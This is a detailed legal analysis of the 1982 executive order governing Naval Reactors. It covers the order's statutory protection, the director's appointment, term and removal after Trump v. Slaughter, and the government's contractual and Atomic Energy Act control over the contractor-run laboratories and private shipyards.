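Congress expected the 1982 order to conflict with the new NNSA Act in places. Under section 2406(c), the order stays in force "except as otherwise specified in this section and notwithstanding any other provision" of the act. Section 2406 therefore prevails over the order, which prevails over the rest of the act.

Public information illustrates the second half of the rule. The NNSA Act requires the Administrator to give his own staff responsibility for personnel, public affairs and relations with Congress. The 1982 order gives the director oversight of public information about naval reactors and a right of concurrence in choosing the people who run the plants. Under section 2406(c), the director keeps both subjects wherever the two texts actually conflict. Without that section, NNSA's press and personnel offices could claim them under the later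 statute.

The clause puts the order above the other provisions of the NNSA Act but not above any other statute. If a tax law, a labor law or a later defense act contradicted the order, a court would have to apply the ordinary rules for conflicting statutes, which usually favor the later and more specific one.

The first half of the rule mainly affects Section 6 of the order, on the director's place in the Department of Energy.

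| Subject | Section 6 of the order (1982) | Section 2406 (1999) | Which applies now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | To the Secretary of Energy, through the assistant secretary for nuclear energy | To the Secretary, through the Administrator | Section 2406 |
| Rank | Deputy Assistant Secretary | Deputy Administrator | Section 2406 |
| Access to the Secretary and senior officials | Direct, on naval nuclear propulsion matters | Direct, with no limit of subject | Section 2406 |
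| Access to the people who supervise, operate or maintain the plants | Direct | Not mentioned | The order |

The better reading is that the right in the last row survives, because section 2406(c) displaces the order only where section 2406 "otherwise" specifies something, and that section contains nothing about plant staff. An Administrator who wanted to control contact with the laboratories might argue that Congress dealt with the whole subject of access in 1999 and left this part out on purpose.

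The director now reports directly to the Administrator, who reports to the Secretary of Energy, but the director may also go straight to the Secretary when he wants to. The director reports one step higher than McKee did, since the Administrator is also an Under Secretary. When the Administrator's post is vacant, the Principal Deputy Administrator exercises its powers, and the director reports through him.

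Section 2406 gives the director direct access to the Secretary but not a direct reporting line. The director can tell the Secretary that he disagrees with the Administrator, but he cannot ignore the Administrator while the Secretary decides. The 1999 act changed nothing on the Navy side.

### From title 42 to title 10

Since 1984 Congress has moved the original sentence twice without changing its meaning. In November 2003 it gathered provisions on the Energy Department's defense work into one statute, the Atomic Energy Defense Act, and Section 1634 became section 2511 of title 50. Congress declared that it was assembling these provisions "without substantive amendment" and that transferring a provision did not change its effect.

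The provision moved a second time on December 18, 2025, when section 3111 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) repealed the old section 2511 and restated it as section 6102 of title 10, the part of the Code on the armed forces. The new section's one sentence, as printed by Counsel Stack, matches the old one word for word.

Section 3111 contains a savings clause, which keeps existing orders, rules and contracts in effect after a repeal or other change in the law. The clause covers actions that the Secretary of Energy or the Administrator took under the Atomic Energy Defense Act. Those actions continue until the President or another authorized person revokes them "in accordance with law".

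The clause does not restore the President's power over the 1982 order. Reagan issued the order on his own authority, not that of the Secretary or the Administrator, so the clause does not cover it. Even if it did, any revocation would have to be "in accordance with law," and section 6102 allows the order to be changed only by statute.

The 2025 act almost certainly did not revive the reporting line through an assistant secretary, even though section 6102 is now 26 years newer than section 2406 and lawyers often resolve a conflict between two statutes in favor of the later one. The provisions "remain" in force, which means they continue as they stood in December 2025, and Congress had already replaced that part of Section 6 by then. Restating an old sentence in the same words is also poor evidence that Congress meant to change anything.

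Congress has not amended section 2406 since 1999, according to the source note in the U.S. Code, and the section still describes the order as in force under Section 1634, in a note to title 42. That note moved in 2003, and Congress repealed its successor in 2025. An opponent of the program could argue that no order is now in force "pursuant to section 1634", so section 2406 protects nothing.

The argument is weak. The citation identifies the order, but the order's number and date already do that. The text of section 2406(c) also keeps the provisions in force. When Congress moves a provision, courts usually read references to the old location as references to the new one. Even if a judge accepted the argument, section 6102 would still protect the order. The director's NNSA post would be in more doubt than his powers, because only section 2406 creates the post.

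### The 2027 defense bill

The defense authorization bill for fiscal year 2027 gave Congress an early chance to correct the 2025 text. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) lists two versions, H.R. 8800 in the House and S. 4784 in the Senate. A House subcommittee's May 2026 draft proposed corrections to eleven of the new title 10 sections, mostly to headings and cross-references (House Armed Services Committee, *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*). Section 6102 is not one of them, and the draft does not fix the outdated citation in section 2406.

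Section 318 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), as the full committee reported it in June, may also be relevant to Naval Reactors. It would clarify which authorities are independent of the Defense Department's executive agent for installation or operational nuclear energy. The section's heading does not name Naval Reactors, but the office is an obvious candidate for such a clarification.

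The House passed its bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The leaders of the two Armed Services committees were still negotiating a final version after Thanksgiving, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*, so the text could still change.

### A President who issues a conflicting order

If a President ordered NNSA to run Bettis and Knolls together with the weapons laboratories, under the Deputy Administrator for Defense Programs, that would contradict Section 5 of the 1982 order. Before 1984, the new order would have taken precedence because it came later and both orders rested on the President's authority. Now a statute backs Section 5, so the Secretary of Energy could not lawfully carry out the new order.

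In its best-known decision on such conflicts, in 1952, the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman, who had ordered the government to seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a President's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress, because he can then rely only on whatever powers the Constitution gives him alone.

A President would answer that command of warships is central to his role as Commander in Chief. This argument has some force for the Navy half of the program. If the law ever stopped a President from deciding which admiral reports to which in wartime, a court might well side with him. The argument has much less force for Bettis and Knolls, which are civilian installations in a department that Congress created. The Constitution also gives Congress the power to make rules for the government of the naval forces,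 so the President's authority is not exclusive even on the Navy side.

Finding someone who could bring the case would be harder. The director could hardly sue his own superiors and keep working for them, and most members of the public could not show the personal injury that federal courts require. A contractor whose instructions came from a different official might have a better claim. But the dispute would probably never reach a judge. Department lawyers would object, the director would go to the armed services committees, and Congress would use its control of the budget. The Code shows no amendments to the 1982 order by later Presidents, so none of this has been seriously tested.

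Many conflicting orders would be lawful in part. If a President set up a White House board to review naval reactor designs and comment on them, the director would have to cooperate, because he would still make the design decisions. Requiring the board's approval before the director could act on a design would take away part of what Section 5 assigns to him.

A President also keeps a good deal of ordinary control. He can tell both Secretaries what policies to follow, settle their disputes, propose a smaller budget, and decide how many nuclear ships to ask Congress for. He can give the director extra work that the two departments have power to do. He cannot alone put different people in charge of the two halves, shorten the eight-year term, or send the director back to reporting through an assistant secretary. (How a director can lose his post is a separate matter, and the rules for it are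 looser.)

In September 2025 President Trump issued an executive order giving the Department of Defense a secondary name, the Department of War. The 1982 order still refers to the Secretary of Defense, and the secondary name does not change who must carry out the Secretary's duties under it.

### A Secretary who reorganizes

Naval Reactors has different protections against reorganization in the two departments, including several in the Department of Energy. The 1977 act prevents the Secretary from abolishing the naval reactors division, and section 6102 keeps the director responsible for the functions listed in the order. In October 2000 Congress added a rule, now section 2409 of title 50, that bars the Secretary from creating, abolishing, altering or merging any unit of NNSA, or transferring any of its functions, apart from exceptions in another section. The rule expressly overrides the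 Secretary's general power to reorganize the department.

Section 2409 names only the Secretary, so an Administrator who tried to move the program's purchasing to NNSA's central staff would not violate it. The move would conflict with section 2406(b), which requires that the deputy have all the functions the order lists, including procurement.

No equivalent of section 2409 covers the Navy, so the protection there comes from the order's provisions and the sentence that keeps them in force. These protect the director's functions and his direct reporting line to the Chief of Naval Operations, but not Code 08's place in the Naval Sea Systems Command, because Section 9 refers only to "any other organizational assignments" the director may have.

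This matters for the reorganization the Navy began in 2026. The Secretary of the Navy could lawfully move Code 08 into one of the new acquisition organizations, or make it a separate command, without consulting Congress about the 1982 order. He could not give a new acquisition chief the final say on buying reactor components, because Section 7 makes the director responsible for procurement. It is arguable whether he could move the contract staff to a new organization, which would leave the director legally responsible for procurement but dependent on people who work for someone else.

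### A Congress that withholds the money

The statutes that protect the order's provisions do not fund the program. Under the Constitution, the Treasury can pay out only what Congress appropriates. If Congress appropriated nothing for naval reactor research, the director would still have direct supervision of two laboratories but no money to operate them, and this would not violate any provision of the 1982 order.

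Small cuts are much more likely, and the 2027 bills contain some. The administration asked for $2.4 billion for Naval Reactors within NNSA. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *FY 2027 HASC NDAA Fact Sheet* (2026) and *FY 2027 SASC NDAA Fact Sheet* (2026) report that the House committee cut this request by $150 million, or about 6 percent, and the Senate committee cut it by $65 million, or just under 3 percent.

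At the same time, the House committee added $145 million to NNSA's weapons activities and the Senate committee added $74 million, so the agency's total hardly changed. The 1999 act raised the director's rank but put his budget in an agency that spends more than 80 percent of its money on weapons work and about 7 percent on naval reactors. The Exchange Monitor's *NDAA advances on party lines with nuclear amendments attached* put the agency's total in the House-passed bill at $32.76 billion.

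These figures are only authorizations. The appropriations acts were also unfinished in late November, and the government was operating under a stopgap law due to expire on December 11.

Congress can also change the program's rules through an appropriations act, which is a law and so satisfies the phrase "until changed by law". If an act barred the use of its funds for the director's supervision of Knolls, it would suspend that part of Section 5 for the year, even without mentioning the 1982 order. The restriction would have to be explicit, because courts are reluctant to find that a spending bill has implicitly repealed a permanent statute. Reducing the program's funding without attaching conditions would leave the director's authority unchanged.

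The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 would make it harder for a President to weaken the program by withholding money that Congress has appropriated for it. He would have to ask Congress to cancel the funds, or defend a delay in spending them as one of the few kinds the act allows.

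## The director's appointment, eight-year term and removal

A President who could not rewrite the 1982 order or withhold the program's money might try to replace its director instead. Sections 2 to 4 of the order set out who is eligible for the job, who makes the appointment and how the appointment ends.

### Qualifications and appointment

Section 2 of the order requires a director "qualified by reason of technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion". An executive who had only run commercial power stations would have the technical background but not the naval experience. The order does not require a particular degree or number of years of experience, or set up a board to examine candidates, so the officials who make the appointment decide whether their choice qualifies. If they interpreted the requirement too loosely, hardly anyone would have standing to challenge them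 in court.

The director may be a civilian or a Navy officer, "active or retired". The word "retired" fits Rickover, who by 1982 had been running the program from the Navy's retired list for almost two decades. Every director since then has been a four-star admiral, according to the *History of Naval Reactors*, and all came from the submarine force.

Under Section 3, the Secretary of the Navy appoints the director for the Navy, and the Secretary of Energy appoints the same person for the Department of Energy. Both secretaries need the President's approval before making the appointment, and the Secretary of the Navy must request it through the Secretary of Defense. Any of these four officials can therefore block a candidate. The NNSA Administrator and the Chief of Naval Operations, to whom the director reports, have no formal part in the choice. The Navy still uses the double title. *Admiral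 Houston visits NNPTC* (Delagarza, 2026), a photograph caption, gives both departments after Houston's name.

The same section of the order sets the term at eight years. The statutes do not specify a length, so the term has the force of law only because section 6102 of title 10, as Counsel Stack prints it, keeps the order's provisions in force.

### Where the Senate comes in

Under section 4 of the order, a Navy officer who becomes director "shall be nominated for the grade of Admiral", and the general law on the highest ranks requires the Senate to confirm that nomination. The order does not give the Senate a separate vote on the appointment as director. An officer normally keeps the grade of admiral only while serving in a four-star post.

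In practice, senators vote on the job as well as the rank, and they can delay the vote for reasons unrelated to reactors. Houston's nomination went to the Senate in May 2023. Senator Tommy Tuberville of Alabama was then blocking senior military promotions because, Defense Daily reported, he objected to the Pentagon paying travel costs for service members who had to leave their state for an abortion. He released hundreds of nominations in early December, but not Houston's. According to USNI News' *Senate Confirms Hundreds of Military Noms After Tuberville Releases Holds* (2023), Admiral James Caldwell was to stay on as director until the Senate acted. The Senate confirmed Houston on December 19, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Houston confirmed by Senate to lead Naval Reactors* (2023).

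A civilian director would probably not need a Senate vote. A civilian has no Navy grade for the Senate to confirm, and Section 4 requires only that the director's pay be fixed at the time of appointment. The director's NNSA post would not require a vote either, because the U.S. Code requires the Senate's consent for the deputies for weapons programs and nonproliferation but not for the naval deputy.

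The Constitution could still require a Senate vote. The Appointments Clause requires confirmation for principal officers, whom *Slaughter's Silence* (Bednar 2026) defines as officials with significant legal authority whose work no other officer directs or supervises. Inferior officers also have significant authority, but they work under a principal officer, and Congress may let a department head appoint them alone. The director appears to be an inferior officer because superiors in both departments can review his decisions. Congress has also supplied the law needed to appoint him without confirmation by keeping Section 3 in force. A challenger would argue that the director sets and enforces his own safety standards and that his superiors seldom overrule him in practice. That argument is reasonable, but the legal test is whether a superior can supervise the officer, and two Secretaries can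 supervise the director.

A retired vice admiral is still a Navy officer, so Section 4 would apply and the Senate would vote on the promotion to admiral. An engineer who had spent her whole career at Bettis could become director without a Senate vote.

### The directors since 1982

The *History of Naval Reactors* gives the years in which each director served:

| Director | In office | Years served | How the term ended |
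|---|---|---|---|
| Kinnaird McKee | 1982–1988 | Between 6 and 7 | Left before eight years were up |
| Bruce DeMars | 1988–1996 | About 8 | Full term |
| Frank Bowman | 1996–2004 | About 8 | Full term |
| Kirkland Donald | 2004–2012 | About 8 | Full term |
| John Richardson | 2012–2015 | About 3 | Left to become Chief of Naval Operations |
| James Caldwell | 2015–2024 | More than 8 | Stayed until the Senate confirmed Houston |
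| William Houston | 2024– | In office | Eight years would end in 2032 |

Rickover ran the civilian half for thirty-three years. The first five directors after him took the same thirty-three years between them.

Rickover had no fixed term, and the only time limits on his service were the Navy's retirement rules. His promotion in 1953 spared him retirement under the first of these. In 1964 he turned 64, the usual retirement age for admirals, and from then on he served as a retired officer whom the Navy recalled to active duty, usually for two years at a time. The administration in office had to approve each renewal, and his friends in Congress made it awkward to refuse.

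Lehman did not have to dismiss Rickover in 1981, because Rickover's latest period of service was about to end and Reagan only had to choose someone else. Under the 1982 order, the director stays in place for the full eight years unless the President acts. McKee therefore had more job security than Rickover from his first day, though he had none of Rickover's standing in Congress.

### Ending a term early

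The Reagan Library text of Section 3 lets the two Secretaries, "with mutual concurrence, terminate or extend the term of the respective appointments". They do not have to give a reason, so they could end a director's term because they disliked his budget requests or wanted someone else.

The word "respective" means that neither Secretary can end either appointment without the other's agreement. If it were omitted, the Secretary of Energy might claim that he could end the Energy appointment on his own, because he makes it. The two halves would then have different heads, which Section 2 forbids.

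Both Secretaries must agree before the director's eight-year term can be ended early or extended. If either refuses, the term remains eight years.

A fixed term, a two-signature rule and for-cause protection are separate rules, though people often confuse them. For-cause protection allows removal only for stated reasons, such as neglect of duty. An official can have one of the three without the others. The directors of the FBI and the members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, illustrate the difference.

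| | Director of Naval Reactors | FBI director | FTC commissioner, before June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of term | Eight years | Ten years | Seven years |
| Who can end it early | Two Secretaries, acting together | The President | The President |
| Reason required | None | None | "Inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office" |

A fixed term alone does little to protect an official from dismissal. In *Parsons v. United States* (1897), a federal prosecutor in Alabama argued that his four-year term entitled him to four years in office. The Supreme Court disagreed and treated the term as a limit on how long he could serve.

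### What happened to the FBI directors

Congress gave FBI directors a ten-year term in 1976, four years after the death of J. Edgar Hoover, who had run the Bureau for 48 years. The Naval Reactors director's eight-year term similarly followed Rickover's very long tenure, and both terms worked partly as limits on how long a director could serve.

The FBI director's ten-year term has been a weak guarantee of tenure. President Clinton dismissed William Sessions in 1993, after a Justice Department report on his conduct. President Trump dismissed James Comey in 2017, less than four years into his term. Christopher Wray resigned in January 2025, with more than two years left, after Trump had announced that he would nominate someone else. None of the three sued, because the 1976 law that set the term does not restrict the President's power to remove the director.

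Comey's dismissal still hurt the President politically. Eight days later the Justice Department appointed a special counsel, whose investigation lasted almost two years. A fixed term draws attention to an early removal because the official clearly had years left to serve. The director of Naval Reactors has this kind of protection too, although a dispute over an admiral few voters have heard of would attract less attention outside Congress.

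### The President and the two signatures

Under the order, removing the head of Naval Reactors takes more than one person's decision, unlike removing an FBI director. Both Secretaries must sign. The President cannot sign for them, but he can tell them to sign and dismiss a Secretary who refuses. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his Attorney General to dismiss the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate break-in. The Attorney General resigned, his deputy also refused, and the next official in line carried out the order. A determined President can likewise find people to sign, but the rule still requires him to involve two departments and gives either Secretary a chance to object or to warn the armed services committees.

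The rule is much stronger against a Secretary acting alone. A department head who appoints an official can normally remove that official unless a statute provides otherwise, as one does here. If the director refused to certify a shipyard's work and delayed an aircraft carrier, the Secretary of the Navy could not replace him without the agreement of the Secretary of Energy, who is not responsible for delivering the carrier.

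Although the Navy routinely moves admirals between posts, the Secretary of the Navy could not lawfully reassign the director to a fleet command without the Secretary of Energy's agreement, because the order would in effect end his term. The President, as Commander in Chief, would have a stronger argument for giving such an order. He can also cut a term short by nominating the director for a more senior post. President Obama nominated Richardson for Chief of Naval Operations in 2015, when his term had five years left, presumably with both Secretaries' agreement.

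Retirement is a smaller risk to a director's tenure. General law requires most admirals to retire at 64 unless the President or the Secretary of Defense defers it, and an administration could refuse to defer it for a director it wanted to remove. But the order allows a retired officer to hold the job, so retirement should not by itself end the appointment.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He claimed no neglect or misconduct and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 ruling that had upheld legal limits on removing an FTC commissioner. On June 29, 2026 the Supreme Court reversed them by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.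 Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the President alone, so he must be able to remove at will the subordinates who use it.

The decision did not directly affect the director of Naval Reactors, who never had for-cause protection. It does call into question the two-signature rule, which also restricts removal. Whether that rule remains valid depends partly on whether the decision applies to inferior officers. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) treats this as unsettled, including whether the President may directly remove someone whom a department head appointed. Bednar thinks the decision covers only principal officers but notes that Roberts repeatedly wrote "subordinates", a broader word.

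The leading case on inferior officers, *United States v. Perkins* (1886), came from the Navy. The Navy had discharged a cadet engineer to save money, although a statute allowed this only after a failed examination or a court-martial. The Supreme Court held that when Congress lets a department head appoint an inferior officer, it may also restrict that officer's removal. *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, 2026) describes the first decision to apply *Perkins* since June. Mary Comans, the chief financial officer of the Federal Emergency Management Agency, had challenged her dismissal, and Judge Michael Nachmanoff ruled that *Perkins* still stood.

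The Trump administration argued in Comans's case that *Perkins* protects only officers with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority. If the Supreme Court accepted that reading, *Perkins* would not protect the director, who sets radiation standards and supervises two laboratories.

A better defense of the two-signature rule than *Perkins* is that the Secretaries of the Navy and Energy both work for the President, who can dismiss either at will. Requiring their agreement slows him down but leaves him in charge. By contrast, the law that the Supreme Court struck down in 1926 required the consent of the Senate, which the President does not control, before he could remove a postmaster. Even if a court decided that the President could remove the director directly, the two-signature rule would still bind each Secretary acting without him.

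A director removed unlawfully might gain little from winning in court. Slaughter waited fifteen months for a final decision and was out of office for most of that time. After a similar wait, an admiral would probably have retired, and a successor would have been making the engineering decisions.

### Do long terms produce technical authority?

The argument for an eight-year term is based on how long it takes to build a reactor. Congress authorized money for the *Nautilus* prototype in 1950, and the submarine first went to sea on nuclear power in January 1955. Engineers began the prototype for a carrier plant in 1956, and the *Enterprise* joined the fleet in November 1961. Each project took about five years. Admirals often spend only two or three years in a post, and a director who did the same would leave before he had to answer for the designs he approved. Eight years is long enough for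 him to see his decisions tested at sea.

A long-serving director also gets to know the work better than the people above him. Caldwell served under three Presidents, four confirmed Secretaries of Energy and four confirmed Secretaries of the Navy. A contractor that disliked his ruling on a weld could not expect to outlast him, as it might a political appointee with eighteen months left.

The objection is that the same advantage makes one person's mistakes hard to correct. Rickover's opposition to simulators is the best example, because training changed only when McKee took over. He was also proud of ignoring other people's rules. *More Than His Moniker*, an article from the military's media service, DVIDS, quotes a television interview in which he recalled banning the book of Navy regulations from his office and throwing out a man who brought one in. A superior without technical training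 has little chance of catching a director's error, and the gap in knowledge widens the longer the director serves.

Rickover's early record is better. His engineers dropped a gas-cooled reactor by the summer of 1950 and continued with two others, one cooled by pressurized water and one by liquid sodium. The sodium plant went into the second nuclear submarine, the first *Seawolf*, and ran for two years. Its steam generators leaked, and sodium reacts violently with water, so the program replaced it with a pressurized-water plant in 1960. Rickover was able to abandon an expensive design in his second decade in charge but was still refusing simulators in his fourth. Two episodes are thin evidence, but they suggest that the danger comes more from a thirty-three-year tenure than from an eight-year term.

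It is harder to show that the eight-year term itself produces the director's authority. Naval Reactors has had only six completed directorships since 1982. All six directors had the same powers, an expert staff and steady support in Congress, any of which might explain their influence. Richardson's three-year tenure could be a useful comparison, but there is no obvious sign that contractors or the fleet took him less seriously.

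Research on other agencies also gives reason for doubt. In Notice & Comment's *Legal and Practical Independence after Slaughter and Cook*, the law professor Zachary Price cites a 2023 study by Neal Devins and David Lewis, who found little correlation between legal protection from removal and a reputation for independence. Price's main exception is the Federal Reserve, which has both the protection and the reputation. He attributes its independence to its reputation for sound technical judgment and to politicians' willingness to defend it, as when a senator stalled nominations to the Fed until the government dropped a criminal investigation of it. The study concerns independence from politicians, which differs somewhat from authority over engineers, but Rickover had a reputation for technical judgment and political allies without any legal protection from removal.

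The order would allow another tenure as long as Rickover's. Section 3 does not limit the number or length of extensions, so the two Secretaries could agree to keep a director for decades. No later director has come close to serving that long.

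## Legal control over contractor-run laboratories and shipyards

Private companies do most of the program's work, and their employees do not work for the director. The 1982 executive order gives the director "direct supervision" of the Bettis and Knolls laboratories, but Reagan addressed that instruction to the Secretary of Energy, so a company that ignored the director would not be violating the order.

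Direct supervision means that the director speaks for the government to the two laboratories, with no other office in between. Many of the Energy Department's other laboratories deal with several offices at once, such as a research funding office, a local site office and a security office. The company's duty to follow the director's instructions comes from its contract, the government's ownership of nearly everything it works with, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which binds private people whether or not they have signed anything.

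### The Fluor contract

Fluor Marine Propulsion, which the engineering group Fluor created for the purpose, has run both laboratories since October 2018. It also runs the Kesselring Site, where the New York prototypes are, and the Naval Reactors Facility in Idaho. The Department of Energy's web page on the contract, *Naval Nuclear Laboratory*, lists all four as parts of one laboratory of that name.

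In July 2018, Naval Reactors awarded Fluor Marine Propulsion two contracts, one for the Navy and one for the Department of Energy. Seapower's *Naval Reactors Awards Naval Nuclear Laboratory Contracts to Fluor Marine Propulsion* put their combined value at about $30 billion over ten years. The signed Energy contract, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Solicitation, Offer and Award*, totals $17,000,250,000, made up of $8.5 billion for the first five years, $8.5 billion for an optional second five, and $250,000 for the handover. The department has since exercised the option, and Defense and Munitions' *Naval Nuclear Laboratory* reported the extension through 2028.

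The sums have grown, and HigherGov, a database of federal awards, now lists a ceiling of $18.5 billion for the Energy contract. It lists $19.2 billion for the Navy contract and records only two bids. Another database entry, Govly's *Definitive Contract #89233018CNR000004*, puts the amount awarded so far under the Energy contract at $14.8 billion. In June 2026 the Defense Department announced $1.03 billion more for the laboratory's work, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Fluor Marine Propulsion receives $1.03 billion mod for Naval Nuclear Lab work* (2026).

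#### Technical direction

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Solicitation, Offer and Award* (2008) is the contract with the Bechtel subsidiary that ran the laboratories before Fluor. The Fluor contract has clauses with the same titles on direction, budgets, staff and fee, so the Bechtel contract is a good guide to the current terms, though the wording may differ.

Bechtel agreed to run the laboratories under "such directions and instructions, not inconsistent with this contract, which DOE may deem necessary". Where DOE gave no instructions, the company had to use its best judgment. Under another clause, Naval Reactors provides "technical and administrative direction and approval for all work".

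These contracts require the company to follow the director's future instructions, whereas an ordinary contract entitles the customer only to the product it describes. The director can change a reactor design every week without renegotiating the contract, but he could not order the company to design aircraft engines, because instructions outside the contract's scope do not bind it.

The government set objectives for the laboratories in areas from reactor physics to valve engineering. Bechtel had to turn these objectives into a detailed seven-year work plan, submit it for approval and update it every year.

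Only a contracting officer, an official with written authority to commit the government, can change the contract's terms or accept work that does not meet them. In 2008 H. A. Cardinali, manager of the Naval Reactors Laboratory Field Office, signed for the government as contracting officer, and the contract assigned its day-to-day administration to the manager of that office. The director's subordinate therefore held both technical and contractual authority. If the contracting officers worked for a separate procurement office, a director could still give technical instructions but would need that office's help to enforce them.

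The department's general rules also apply to the laboratories through the contract. An attachment lists the applicable directives, so a change to the list changes the company's duties. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Amendment of Solicitation/Modification of Contract* of September 2018, issued just before Fluor took over, added a newer directive on emergency management and dropped a manual on telecommunications security. It also shows that government approval extends to detailed matters of employment. Fluor needs the contracting officer's consent to reimburse severance pay above three weeks' wages, and must submit its policy on work clothes. The amendment caps long-service awards at $250,000 a year and allows the night shift in Idaho a 25-minute paid meal break.

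#### Costs and fee

Westinghouse received a fee of about 5 percent in 1949. For fiscal years 2009 to 2016, Bechtel's fixed fee was about $58 million, or 0.8 percent of estimated costs of $7.2 billion. Fluor bid lower, agreeing to take half the maximum fee under the U.S. Department of Energy's formula, where Bechtel had taken 82.5 percent. The department's *Amendment of Solicitation/Modification of Contract* of October 2019 lists Fluor's fee for the first two years as $5.3 million and $5.2 million, about 0.3 percent of the average yearly estimate.

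Because the fee is fixed, the company loses no money when an instruction makes a design more expensive. This fee arrangement probably explains the director's control over the laboratories as much as any clause on technical direction does. A company that earned more by keeping costs down would have a reason to resist another year of tests.

The director's staff also control funding. The department sets spending ceilings in financial plans and can change them on its own. Under the Bechtel contract, Naval Reactors could limit staff numbers, travel and overtime. When Fluor's funds are running low, it must warn the department. Once it has only enough left to cover existing commitments, it must stop making new ones, and the contract is treated as terminated unless the two sides agree otherwise.

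If the contracting officer rejects a cost, Bechtel has fifteen days under its contract to repay it. After that, the officer may deduct the money from the company's fee. A single rejected bill of $5 million would cancel Fluor's fee for a year.

#### Staff and parent companies

Bechtel did its own hiring, and under its contract its workers were not government employees. But it agreed to fill key management positions from within the naval reactors program, and to appoint outsiders only in exceptional cases and with prior approval. It also had to consult the contracting officer before moving people to other parts of its business.

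This gives the director broader authority than the 1982 order does. His right of concurrence under the order covers people who supervise, operate or maintain propulsion plants, which a laboratory's head of design or finance does not obviously do. The contract covers whichever positions are on its list, and Fluor's list includes a manager in the internal audit group.

Both operators are subsidiaries with no other business, so the government also made their parent companies answerable for performance. The Bechtel contract did not bind the government until the parent companies had guaranteed performance. Fluor gave a similar guarantee and named a responsible corporate official, Tom D'Agostino, the president of its government business and a former head of NNSA. The department may contact him, or any board member who oversees the laboratory, about a performance problem.

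#### Replacing the operator

The government can terminate federal contracts of this kind for default, when the company has failed to perform, or for its own convenience, when the company has done nothing wrong. It can also let a contract expire. The Fluor contract can last no more than ten years after the handover, so the department must hold a new competition or arrange an extension before October 2028.

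Changing operators costs the government little because the staff stay. In 2008, Bechtel Bettis ran one laboratory and a Lockheed Martin subsidiary ran the other. A new contract transferred all their employees to a single new operator, initially with the same base pay and benefits. The change to Fluor in 2018 took about three months and cost an estimated $250,000, for an organization that costs around $1.7 billion a year to run.

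### Government property

The government owns the laboratories' land, buildings, test reactors and fuel. Under the Bechtel contract, the operator buys equipment "for the Government", and the department's usual property clause gives the government title to it. A company that loses the contract has no right to stay on the site and can take little property with it.

This spares the President the problem that Truman had with the steel mills, because at Bettis and Knolls there is nothing to seize.

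The government also controls the information. Bechtel could use what it learned only for work under the contract, unless the government approved another use. It had to submit any publication, photograph or advertisement about the work at least eight weeks ahead, and the rule lasted for twenty years from the date of the contract. If a court or another agency demanded documents, the company had to notify the government promptly and could not release them without its agreement. (A company cannot contract its way out of a valid subpoena, so in practice this gives government lawyers time to fight one.)

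### The Atomic Energy Act

#### Information

Under the Atomic Energy Act, Restricted Data includes data on the use of nuclear material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. Much of the physics of civilian power stations is now public, but the detailed design of a submarine reactor is not. The classification applies as soon as someone works the data out, whether or not that person has a contract. Passing on Restricted Data can lead to prison, and the maximum sentence is life if the offender meant to harm the United States. A separate section punishes contractors and their current or former employees who knowingly give it to anyone not authorized to receive it.

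An engineer who needs Restricted Data must also have a clearance from the Energy Department. Revoking it would effectively remove the engineer from the laboratory, whoever employed them. But the revocation procedure deals with security risks, and the employee can contest the decision, so a director could not lawfully use it to settle a technical dispute.

Some information about naval reactors is sensitive but unclassified, and the act's secrecy rules do not cover it. Fluor's contract has a separate clause to protect it, and export-control law limits who can receive it abroad.

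#### Inventions

Under section 152 of the act, an invention made under a department contract for nuclear work belongs to the government unless the department gives up its claim. In 1980, Congress let universities and small businesses keep the inventions they made with federal money, but it allowed an exception for government-owned, contractor-run Energy Department facilities that mainly do naval propulsion or weapons work. The exception matters because an operator that owned the patents on a reactor design would be hard to replace.

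#### Accidents

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which amended the Atomic Energy Act, makes the government pay when a nuclear accident at one of these sites injures the public. The Energy Department must indemnify its contractors up to a limit in the billions of dollars, even if the contractor was at fault. A 1974 law commits the government to pay proven claims from an accident involving a warship's reactor.

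Without the indemnity, a company would probably have little reason to run a set of nuclear sites for $5 million a year. But the indemnity also removes one of the usual reasons for a private company to be careful, since the government would pay the public's claims. The government therefore has to rely more on supervision. The Bechtel contract still let the department reduce the company's fee for an environmental failure or for mishandling classified information.

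### Privately owned shipyards

Electric Boat and Newport News own their yards, and the order's "direct supervision" clause does not cover them. The Navy buys ships from the companies, so the director's control over the builders depends on what the Navy puts into the purchase contracts.

The Navy's contract with a shipyard requires the yard to meet Naval Reactors' specifications for the reactor plant, including those for welding procedures, cleanliness and workers' qualifications. The director has no say in the yard's hiring, but the Navy can refuse a weld by someone who has not passed the required tests.

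The usual federal inspection clause lets the government inspect and test at any reasonable stage, including during manufacture, and reject work that does not conform to the contract. It requires the yard to give inspectors facilities and help. After the government accepts an item, it has recourse only for hidden defects, fraud, gross mistakes and anything covered by a warranty, so the program concentrates on catching problems during construction.

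Naval Reactors keeps its own representatives at the yards, and they report to the director. A separate Navy office, the Supervisor of Shipbuilding, administers the contract. This split has a legal purpose, because if a representative told a foreman to do something beyond the specifications, the yard could claim that the Navy had changed the contract and owed it more money. The representative's job is therefore to insist on what the contract already requires, and any instruction that adds work should go through a contracting officer.

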